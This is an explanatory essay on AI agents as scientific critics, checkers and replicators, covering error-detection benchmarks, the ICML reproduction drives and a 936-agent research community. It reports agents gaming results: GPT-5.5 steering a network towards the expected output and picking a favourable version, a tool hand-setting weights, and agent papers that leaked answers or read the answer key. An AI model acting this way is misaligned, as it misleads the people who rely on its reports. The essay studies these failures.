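The Cogitate Consortium used the method on a much larger scale to test two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its proponents think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain. Leading proponents of both theories signed the protocol, which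 Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* before the consortium announced its results.

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe the experiment, in which 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes while researchers recorded their brain activity with one of three methods. Teams without a commitment to either theory collected and analysed the data. For the two methods that did not need electrodes inside the skull, they tuned the analysis on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest. They had preregistered the predictions and the criteria for passing and failing.

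| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about an image? | The prefrontal cortex is involved | The back of the brain is enough | Both areas held an image's category, but only the back reliably held its orientation |
| What happens while the image stays in view? | A prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back of the brain throughout | There was no prefrontal burst at the end. Some activity at the back lasted, but information about orientation did not |
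| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal and specialised visual areas, briefly | Areas at the back of the brain, throughout | The preregistered measure supported neither theory, and an exploratory one fitted workspace theory |

Insensitive instruments are unlikely to explain the missing prefrontal burst, because the same area responded strongly when the image appeared. Integrated information theory's failed prediction about synchronisation is less clear-cut, because only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in the early visual areas that the prediction concerned. Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict and printed the opponents' interpretations alongside their own.

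A public dispute followed. The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, reviewed the paper and doubted that it meaningfully tested the theories. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that criticised the experiment and called integrated information theory pseudoscience. The psychologist Joel Snyder objected that other theories could have produced the same predictions. Proponents of integrated information theory said the results supported two of their three predictions, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace theorists have also published their own interpretation.

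Agreeing in advance could not remove the Duhem–Quine problem, which is that a prediction may fail because an auxiliary assumption is wrong. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* argues that all three predictions were peripheral, because deriving activity in a particular part of the brain from either theory's core takes many extra assumptions. Theorists could drop one of those assumptions and keep the core. But the preregistration made them commit to the assumptions publicly, so outsiders can now see what each theory has to give up. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told the newspaper that the most one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds".

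### Which parts of this can agents have?

The human collaborations relied on rivals with a real stake in the outcome, conflicting predictions, a test both sides accepted, and a neutral party. Most of these conditions can be reproduced with agents. A scaffold can require two agents to write down conflicting predictions, lock both the predictions and the analysis code, and have an ordinary program run the test. The program would keep reliable records and favour neither side. A third language model would be a weaker arbiter because it might share a mistaken assumption with both agents.

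It is harder to give agents a stake in the outcome. Hertwig and Kahneman defended their own views, whereas an agent told to defend a hypothesis has only an assigned role. A role can bias an agent's analysis, as Miao and colleagues' personas did, but bias is what the procedure is meant to contain. A real opponent is useful because they know where the other theory is weak and want to test it there. Two copies of the same model have the same knowledge, so if one misses a confounder when arguing for a claim, the other may miss it when arguing against the claim.

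Having no stake could also be an advantage, since an agent might accept a failed test more readily than Kahneman or Treisman did. But in the chemistry run that Ríos-García and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rescued its isopropyl ester hypothesis although nobody had told it to defend one. A scaffold can still apply the agreed rule and record the claim as refuted, even if the losing agent doesn't concede.

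Setting rival agents against each other achieves little unless they first agree on a test. Fa and Culjak gave two agents opposite goals in analyzing the health survey, but the agents did not agree beforehand on an analysis or on a result that would count against either of them. Their work therefore did not help resolve the question of vitamin D and depression.

### The falsification-first standard

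Fa and Culjak propose a "falsification-first" standard for claims that agents help to produce from existing data. Each claim would come with evidence that someone had seriously tried to refute it. An agent would suggest other explanations and run the checks the claim would be most likely to fail if it resulted from confounding, a biased sample, measurement error or an arbitrary choice of analysis. Journals would ask for an analysis package that others can run, and reviewers could have their own agents attack the main claim.

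Surviving these attacks would not establish the claim. Fa and Culjak hold that an agent's output in an empirical science is a hypothesis, not a publishable conclusion, until experiments confirm it. This is hard to reconcile with their advice to journals on how to review such claims, unless journals publish them clearly labelled as hypotheses.

They insist on experiments because reanalysis cannot supply information that the data lack. They argue, drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that a causal conclusion depends on assumptions about how the data arose, which correlations in those data cannot test. For example, if the health survey did not ask about time outdoors, one agent could credit vitamin D and its rival time outdoors, and both explanations would fit the data however the agents analysed them. A randomised trial of vitamin D could distinguish between the two explanations.

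The income study resolved a conflict without new data because existing data could show how happiness differs between richer and poorer people. The paper states that it did not measure what a rise in income does to anyone. Rival agents could settle a descriptive question like this by reanalysis if the data are detailed enough, but to decide between two causes they will usually need an experiment, or at least data in which one cause varies without the other.

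Fa and Culjak expect the problem to be temporary, because agents that control automated laboratories will be able to run such experiments themselves. They have not tested the standard or specified how many attacks a claim must survive. They also suggest that the agent that wrote the analysis should critique it, but that agent might overlook the same flaws twice.

### When does a second critic help?

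Suppose two critics each miss 20% of the flaws in a set of papers. If their misses are independent, the second critic misses 20% of the flaws the first one missed, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their misses are partly correlated and the second critic misses 60% of what the first one missed, together they miss 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. If they miss exactly the same flaws, together they still miss 20%, and adding a hundred more critics with the same blind spots would not help.

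*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model makes a better second critic than the same model used again. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. The reviewers were Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%.

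That gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than an independent one. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and Song says the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash was just as different from Claude, but it did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

Starting a fresh session made little difference to how well Claude reviewed the work. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was 28.6% when it saw only the finished work and 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the conversation that had produced it. The difference could easily be due to chance.

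Using different models reduced the overlap between reviews only moderately. Two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. The errors were planted, so they were not necessarily mistakes that Claude tends to make or overlook. A different model might help more with mistakes of that kind. The reviewed material was software work, where a critic doesn't have to judge whether evidence supports a scientific claim.

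Song cites further evidence that models share mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models made more similar errors. Two agents that independently reach the same conclusion may therefore be making the same mistake.

### Overlap between reviewers of real papers

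Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.0 Pro. Criticisms by different AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3.1% for different human reviewers. Using models from three companies did not produce nearly as much variety as a human panel.

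By another count in the same paper, one human reviewer raised 25.8% of the points that another had raised, so the 3.1% figure does not mean that human reviewers almost never agree. The 3.1% is probably the match rate for pairs of individual criticisms. An average human review contains nearly nine criticisms, so each criticism has many chances to match one in another review. The study's design may also have increased the overlap between AI reviewers. They ran on the same scaffold, and because each could make at most five criticisms, they may all have concentrated on the most obvious problems.

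About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in the human reviews. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can complement human ones, but that a panel of only AI reviewers would probably reduce the diversity of views.

### Critics that give way and critics that invent objections

Critics can become useless when they see one another's conclusions. Song describes an earlier pilot in which a worker, a verifier and a director, all played by one model, handled a task in turn. When the later stages could see the earlier conclusions, they confirmed them. Xiao and Yu's agents also tended to continue a dead-end search, even when told that a previous assistant had started it. A critic that receives only the claim, the data and the code has fewer earlier judgments to defer to.

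This is a particular problem for debate, where agents argue with each other before one of them, or a separate judge, decides. Each debater has to read the other's case and may be persuaded by a fluent but wrong argument. Song adds that systems of this kind typically run every role on a single model, so the debaters are also likely to share blind spots. There is little direct evidence on whether debate makes research findings more reliable. The reviewers in the two studies above worked separately, and Ríos-García and colleagues left debate out of their comparison of scaffolds.

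Critics can also object too much. In another of Song's earlier experiments, a second round of review by the same model produced 62% more false alarms and found no more of the real errors. Kim and colleagues report that AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewer of each paper, partly because they exaggerated minor issues. When asked to be critical, Balani and Panda's model dismissed a real effect almost every time.

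Independent critics make this worse if a single objection is enough to reject a claim. If two independent critics each wrongly object to 10% of sound claims, together they will reject 1 − 0.9² = 19% of them. Independence therefore nearly doubles the number of sound claims rejected, while cutting missed flaws from 20% to 4%.

Even an accurate objection can show little. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one AI reviewer examined a program for simulating how molecules move. It pointed out that the program might crash if it had stored several very similar molecular shapes, and reported that the code did crash on an input built to contain such shapes. This showed that the program could fail, but not that the problem had affected any simulation in the paper. Inspecting the stored shapes from those simulations would have been a better test.

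The rule about written predictions would help sort such objections. Before anyone runs a check, the critic would write down what it expects to find if the claim is false, and the defender would write down what it expects if the claim is true. In this example, both would have predicted a crash on the constructed input, so the check could not have settled their disagreement.

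## Can AI checkers tell a false result from a sound one?

The best AI checkers now find nearly all the errors that researchers plant in test papers, but it is much less clear that they can tell a false claim from a true one. A paper can contain errors and still reach a sound conclusion, and a failed reproduction may be due to missing files or the checker's mistakes. When few papers are flawed, even a good checker can raise more false alarms than correct ones.

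### Three different checks

An AI checker can look for errors in a paper, reproduce its numbers by rerunning the original analysis on the original data, or replicate its claim with new data or a new implementation. A paper can pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

| Check | What a pass shows | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for errors | The checker found no error of the kinds it looks for | The paper has a mistake, which may not affect its conclusion |
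| Reproducing the numbers | The data and code produce the reported results | Files are missing, software has changed, or the number is wrong |
| Replicating the claim | The effect appears again in new data or new code | The claim is false, the new test was too weak, or the checker made a mistake |

Even a result that passes the last two checks can have the wrong explanation. For example, the link between vitamin D and fewer depressive symptoms might appear again in a later survey and still be due to time spent outdoors.

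In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the published data and code of 4,452 articles from five leading economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices (78%). In 963 of the 1,908 articles it tested for dependence on individual observations, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. An estimate near zero can double without any practical consequence, so this doesn't mean that half of the conclusions are fragile, but it does show that a reproducible estimate can still depend on one observation.

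### How well checkers find planted errors

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, studied checkers that look for errors. Their Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project had used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. Expert review of every paper would have cost too much, so the team needed an automated checker and a way to test it.

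CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) is a codebook that sorts the errors a policy evaluation can contain into types. Checkers were tested mainly on papers with one planted error each and scored on recall, the share of known errors they found. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, had a recall of around 30%. By February 2026, the best models found five in six errors, and in July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%.

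Checking also became much cheaper. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest cost of finding a fifth fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Combinations of mostly open-weight models were especially good value.

High recall is not enough, because a checker that objected to every sentence would find every error. The team also measured precision, the share of a checker's findings that are valid, by having an expert judge them. They tested precision on Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they selected it, so the 99% recall and the precision result come from different models.

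Recall also fell when a paper contained more than one error, as papers outside a benchmark normally do. A check of 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, though many were small, according to an Economist article quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026).

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the checkers' confidence scores were too poorly calibrated to show when human review is unnecessary. If a checker were well calibrated, about 90% of the findings it reported with 90% confidence would be right, and people could concentrate on the doubtful ones.

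### Why natural errors may be harder to find

Researchers test checkers on planted errors because nobody has a complete list of the errors in real papers, and recall can't be measured without one. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because planting an error usually means changing one passage of a consistent paper, and a checker can notice that the passage no longer fits the rest. By contrast, if an economist merges two datasets incorrectly, every table and sentence that follows will be consistent with the mistake.

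AI checkers also have difficulty with errors of omission. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten papers, in which every system struggled with this kind. The paper adds that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real research. A checker could therefore score well on a benchmark and still miss the most common or most important kinds.

AI checkers find a smaller share of subtle errors, even when researchers plant them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a test on astrophysics and machine-learning papers with planted errors of graded severity. The best systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors. Two open-weight models trained to review machine-learning papers found less than 3% of all the errors, even in that field.

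Checkers can also be tested on known errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a listed error. The second figure probably understates o3's precision, because SPOT counted every flag outside its list as false, even if it pointed to a real error that nobody had noticed. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current checkers.

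*Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) describes a smaller test of this kind on newer models. The economist Alexis Akira Toda asked three models to check published papers containing errors that Toda had helped to correct or point out. According to the article that Cowen quotes, Toda concluded that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but cannot yet reliably replace the person who finds it. Toda already knew where the errors were and planned to challenge the models' answers as needed, which would be harder for a user checking an unfamiliar paper.

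### Training an agent to replicate papers

Replication requires an agent to run an experiment itself. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 replication tasks built from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in science. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure removed. It has an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to run its own experiment and produce the figure. If the original experiment was too large to run within those limits, the agent has to design a faithful smaller version.

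These tasks have no single right answer, so the team used language models to grade them. One model writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. A coding agent then examines the original figure and the replicating agent's code and trace, and gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the result supports the paper's claim
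- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether the agent followed its instructions and avoided cheating

The overall score is the average of the five. To validate it, the team asked experts to rank attempts at the same task and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The τ was 0.19 between the judge and the experts, and 0.30 between two experts. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.19 means that the judge and an expert agree about which of two attempts is better roughly 60% of the time. The judge's scores are therefore noisy, but two experts agree only slightly more often, about 65% of the time. The team had picked the tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher.

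Falck and colleagues used the judge's scores to train Faraday, an agent based on a 27-billion-parameter model. Faraday plans and supervises the work, and can hand the coding to Codex running GPT-5.5, a model at least a hundred times larger. On test papers from fields outside its training, Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks when each of those models worked alone. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Faraday was directing GPT-5.5, so it did not beat the larger models unaided. Automatically optimising GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds did little to narrow the gap.

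One task shows why matching the figure is not enough. The original study, Voyager, tested whether skills an agent learned through exploration would help it with new tasks. Faraday ran a learning phase and then tried those skills on new tasks. Claude's best attempt supplied ready-made skills, including ones that solved the new tasks, so it never tested whether learned skills transfer.

Part of Faraday's lead may come from learning what this judge rewards. Experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons, but the team had chosen cases where the judge already favored Faraday by a wide margin. Falck and colleagues say these comparisons don't show whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

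### Would a skilled replicator report a failure?

Replica rewards agreement with the original paper. If an agent flawlessly replicates the experiment behind a false claim and finds no effect, a literal reading of the rubric could give it full marks on three criteria but nothing for matching the figure or supporting the claim, for a score of 0.6. An agent that confirmed the false claim could score up to 1.

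Most of the papers are well known and their main results are presumably correct, so during training a mismatch usually means that the agent has made a mistake and should try again. If a paper's result were false, the habit of trying again would lead the agent to keep changing its experiment until it matched the paper's result, which would be a form of p-hacking.

Faraday avoided some ways of faking agreement. In one task, a neural network failed to learn, and the coding tool tried to set its weights by hand. Faraday stopped this and found a way to train the network properly, whereas GPT-5.5 working alone steered its network towards the expected behaviour and then selected a favourable version. Because Faraday's training eventually worked, this case does not show what Faraday would have reported if it had kept failing.

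Falck and colleagues also tested Faraday on 20 invented variations of published experiments, ten of which changed the claim. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. But a language model made up the new claims, so some may be false, and the judge had not been validated on such tasks. A more direct test would mix papers whose results are known to be wrong with sound ones and count how often the agent supports each kind.

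### Missing files and false claims at ICML

Several groups used agents to check papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One company, SAI, ran experiments from the 168 papers chosen for oral presentation, less than 1% of all submissions. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that only 104 of these papers had public code. It puts the median cost of a full reproduction at about $8,900, with 17 papers costing more than $100,000 each.

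SAI's agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only 8. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives these counts out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, while 机器之心 gives them out of 105 completed reproductions. With either total, fewer than one paper in ten had more than 80% of its claims reproduced.

Many of these failures leave the claims untested. Some papers lacked essential files or depended on software that no longer worked, and four relied on models that had since gone offline. Other failures were real contradictions. One paper described a method that trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure for the released model was 6.31%. Another included a table of results from a judge model that appeared nowhere in its code, so the table is unsupported but not necessarily wrong.

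A single reproduction score does not show these differences. If an agent confirmed three of a paper's ten claims, the paper would score 30% whether the agent refuted the other seven or could not test them.

alphaXiv and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, organised a larger effort. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* asked participants to test papers claim by claim with coding agents and publish a logbook of each attempt. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people took part over 19 days and produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. It judged 266 papers (12%) to be fully reproduced.

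About half of the papers therefore had no verified claim, but fewer than a quarter had a claim that failed or was in dispute. At least 26% had no claim of either kind, so the attempts did not settle whether any of the claims in those papers were correct.

Auditing code without repeating the whole experiment is more precise but narrower in scope. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agent called AuditOwl to compare papers with their code. They sampled 100 papers from NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, and found code for 87. After an agent tried to refute each finding in a separate pass, 609 discrepancies remained, mostly incomplete code and methods that differed from their description. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect, or 10% if trivial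 ones are included. But correctly finding that some code is missing does not establish whether the paper's result is false.

### How a checker refutes a true claim

Agents that try to replicate research sometimes fail on results that are almost certainly true. Falck and colleagues report that Faraday failed to replicate several results that they were confident the original researchers had obtained rigorously. They do not treat any of Faraday's failures as evidence against a paper.

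Scaling down an experiment makes such failures more likely. A method that helps only large models may show no benefit in a small one, and a small experiment may have too little power to detect a real effect. Scaling down can also make the test too easy. When Falck and colleagues showed some of Faraday's replications to the original authors, one replied that "the problem selected is probably too easy". A claim could pass such a test even if it were false under the conditions the paper describes.

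In the ICML challenge, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. For each paper, either at least one team was wrong or the teams had tested different versions of the claim. Many papers come without code, according to Hugging Face's guide for agents. An agent that has to write its own code is attempting a replication, and if the replication fails, the error may be in the agent's code.

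The more claims agents check in a paper, the more likely they are to wrongly reject at least one. The challenge covered 35,908 claims, or about 16 per paper. Suppose every claim were true, and the agents and their judge wrongly rejected just 1.6% of them, independently of one another. The chance that a paper would have at least one rejected claim is 1 − 0.984¹⁶, or about 23%, the same share the challenge reported. Many of the rejections were probably correct, and the agents may not have tested every claim, but even a low error rate could produce a figure that large.

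### How many alarms are false?

Even when a checker gives one verdict per paper, the share of its alarms that are false depends on the share of papers that are flawed. Suppose a checker flags 95% of flawed papers and 10% of sound ones. If it examines 2,000 papers and 5% are flawed, it flags 95 of the 100 flawed papers and 190 of the 1,900 sound ones, so two in three alarms are false. If half of the papers are flawed, it flags 950 flawed papers and 100 sound ones, so only about one alarm in ten is false.

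| Papers that are flawed | Correct alarms | False alarms | False share of alarms | Flawed share of papers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 190 | 67% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 190 | 180 | 49% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 950 | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 84% | 1,596 | 32 | 2% | 23% |

The 10% and 84% rows correspond to the published figures that Cowen quotes. An AI checker found at least one severe error in 842 of the 1,000 APE papers, and the check of 100 papers from top economics journals found a grave error in one in ten. The two checks used different methods, so their results are not directly comparable.

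These figures come from checking, so they may differ from the true rates. A checker with a 10% false-alarm rate would flag one paper in ten even if none were flawed. The journal figure is more credible than one from a checker alone because a human reviewer also looked for serious errors.

Precision measured on one collection of papers or data may not hold for another. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes detectors for wrong values in materials data. When 15% of the records were wrong, the detectors found 81% of the errors with 85% precision. If only 1.5% were wrong, and the detectors still found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged the same share of correct records, their precision would drop to about 33%.

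The result also depends on what counts as a flaw. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 to find mistakes in published AI papers. It reports that the checker flagged at least one objective error in 99.2% of papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper, and that its precision was 83.2%. If nearly every paper gets a flag, the flag does not separate false results from sound ones, so someone also has to judge whether the error affects the conclusion.

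### Who should review the alarms?

When flaws are rare, a person should confirm each flagged flaw before anyone rejects or retracts a paper. In the 5% example, discarding every flagged paper would remove 190 sound results along with 95 flawed ones.

Papers written by research agents are currently closer to the bottom of the table. Most alarms about them would be correct, so a system could send the flagged papers straight back to the agent for correction. The papers that pass need more human attention, because nearly a quarter of them would still be flawed in the 84% example. As agents improve and flaws become rarer, a larger share of the alarms will be false, and people will have to spend more of their time checking alarms.

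A second AI checker can reduce this work if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the 5% example, such a checker with the same accuracy would confirm about 90 of the 95 correct alarms and only 19 of the 190 false ones, so 17% of the confirmed alarms would be false. But AI reviewers tend to repeat one another. If the second checker confirmed half of the false alarms, more than half of the confirmed alarms would still be false. Verdicts can also change with the choice of judge, as they did when a second model regraded the agents' follow-up papers.

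Some audits already leave this step to an AI. *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (Cowen, 2026) describes one in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra separately examined 138 papers, and a third agent tried to refute each problem they found. The audit reported 2,035 problems and rated 147 as serious enough to change a headline number. These are allegations about named economists' work, and the counts do not show how many are correct.

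People reviewing an alarm need evidence they can check quickly. About half of AuditOwl's findings came with a test the reviewer could run, and all cited specific places in the paper and the code. Running the code also seems to make agent referees more reliable, according to *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), which describes an agent-run research community. When a replication fails, a useful test is whether the agent's program can reproduce an undisputed result. If it can't, the failure is weak evidence against the paper.

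## What happens when agents get credit for negative results?

When negative results earn as much credit as positive ones, agents report many of them. In the largest trial so far, from November 2026, fewer than a quarter of 936 agent-written studies reported support for their main hypothesis. The trial had no comparison group without the credit rule, so it can't show that the rule was the cause. Many of the agents also mistakenly treated a failure to find an effect as proof that there was none.

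### Why instructions don't remove the incentive

Suppose an agent earns one credit for each significant result it reports and nothing for a null result. As before, 10% of its hypotheses are true, and its tests have power 0.8 and α = 0.05. If it tests each hypothesis once, it earns 0.125 credits per hypothesis on average. If it tests each hypothesis ten times independently and reports one significant result whenever it gets any, it earns 0.46, nearly four times as much. Telling the agent to be rigorous doesn't change how much credit each strategy earns.

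Credit can matter even if the agent doesn't want it. If developers train a model on such scores, training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high ones. If a scaffold keeps only the best-scoring papers, a disproportionate share of them will come from runs with many tries. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites work by Smaldino and McElreath showing the same process among human scientists, where selecting for publications can spread weak methods even if nobody cheats.

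The published literature may push agents in the same direction. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan estimates a gap of 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. An agent that read only the early papers on ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs out with use, could propose it as a promising topic, although a large replication in 2016 found little support for it. Chauhan also calculates that AI research systems could amplify the gap 2.18 times, but that figure is the product of three assumed multipliers. The estimate of the gap is also rough, because a replication can miss a real effect.

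Models also seldom predict that an effect will be absent. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 models the research puzzles from recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. The human authors had predicted an absent effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model made such predictions much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had predicted that an effect would be absent, none of the models did. Credit for negative results rewards an agent for reporting that an effect it expected didn't appear, but that credit alone may not lead the agent to ask where an effect should be absent.

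Giving equal credit for positive and negative results removes the reward for repeatedly testing the same hypothesis, because the agent earns one credit per hypothesis whatever it finds. But a test with statistical power 0.1 then earns as much credit as one with power 0.8, and the weaker test usually takes fewer resources.

### A society of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. According to Maier, the experiment began with one laboratory, grew to five and then to 35. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Together, the agents produced 936 studies and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million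 reported numbers to the files they came from.

Most of the experiments trained or examined open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running code. The topics also included solar physics and checks of medical studies (בליזובסקי, 2026, *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים*). Still, the results mainly concern a field where experiments are quick to repeat, and they may not carry over to one where each attempt takes months in a laboratory.

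Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, and agents cited both equally often. The main hypothesis was supported in 22.6% of the studies, compared with the 96% that Scheel and colleagues found in standard psychology papers. This difference may be because the agents tested less plausible hypotheses, not because they were more honest than psychologists. They may also have reported negative results for reasons unrelated to credit. To test whether credit made a difference, someone would have to run similar agents on the same topics with credit only for positive results.

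The low figure does not show that the tests were good either. If every study ran one test with α = 0.05, quite different situations would produce it:

| Power of the tests | Hypotheses that are true | Studies reporting support | True hypotheses among those not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 23% | 22.6% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 22.6% | 64% |

In the first case, the agents correctly rejected many bad ideas. In the second, most of the ideas they reported as failures were right.

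Nearly a third of the first laboratory's agents (20 of 62) openly corrected something they had claimed before the paper came out. They made 32 such corrections, often within hours of announcing a result. Other agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved output files, and reproduced every claim they tested. The ledger probably helped, because it guards against the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found.

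### The agents' own journal

In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, which handled 1,408 reviews for a total of $52.65. Its referees were language models that read only the text of each paper.

The laboratory once ran out of credit to run the referees, so the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions itself. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious problem in each. In the first, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. The second study's prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third study's script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

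A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent had checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment, and withdrawn the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from the reported 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

The journal also tested its text-only referees on 16 flawed drafts and their corrected versions, which openly described the limitation. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones. The editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". At these rates, if half of all drafts are flawed, an objection raises the chance that a draft is flawed from 50% to 52%.

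An author who discloses a weakness should not fare worse than one who hides it. If credit depended on these referees, an agent would gain almost nothing by correcting its paper, and might do better by not mentioning the weakness.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that the agents had deposited:

| Criticism | Number tested | Overturned the paper's headline conclusion |
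|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The headline finding therefore held up against about half of the major criticisms, while a fifth of the minor ones overturned it. An editor who accepted every major criticism and ignored every minor one would have rejected some findings that held up and kept some that were overturned. The scripts may contain errors, and several criticisms can concern the same paper, so these counts don't measure how many papers were wrong.

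### Why a null result does not prove there is no effect

The agents interpreted their failures less carefully. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed.

A non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no effect. The data may be equally unsurprising if there is an effect, as in the second agent's imprecise analysis of the health survey. *Statistical significance and its critics* explains that anyone who accepts the null hypothesis after every non-significant result will often be wrong, because many tests are unlikely to detect even meaningful effects.

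Human scientists make this mistake about as often. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles interpreted it as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology*, by Aczel and colleagues, is the closest match to the agents' figure. It also looked at abstracts, and found the error in 72%.

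These rates depend on how researchers count. Murphy and colleagues counted softer wording, such as a statement that two groups were "similar". *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* counted it separately, and found that only 29% of 63 interpretations in abstracts claimed outright that there was no effect. The agents were probably no worse than psychologists, and may have learned the habit from papers like the ones these studies examined.

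### How an equivalence test differs

An experiment can't show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can show that any effect is too small to matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, called two one-sided tests. The researcher sets equivalence bounds, the limits of the range of effects too small to be of interest. One test's null hypothesis is that the true effect lies above the upper bound, and the other's is that it lies below the lower bound. If both tests reject their null hypotheses at α = 0.05, the researcher can conclude that the effect lies within the bounds.

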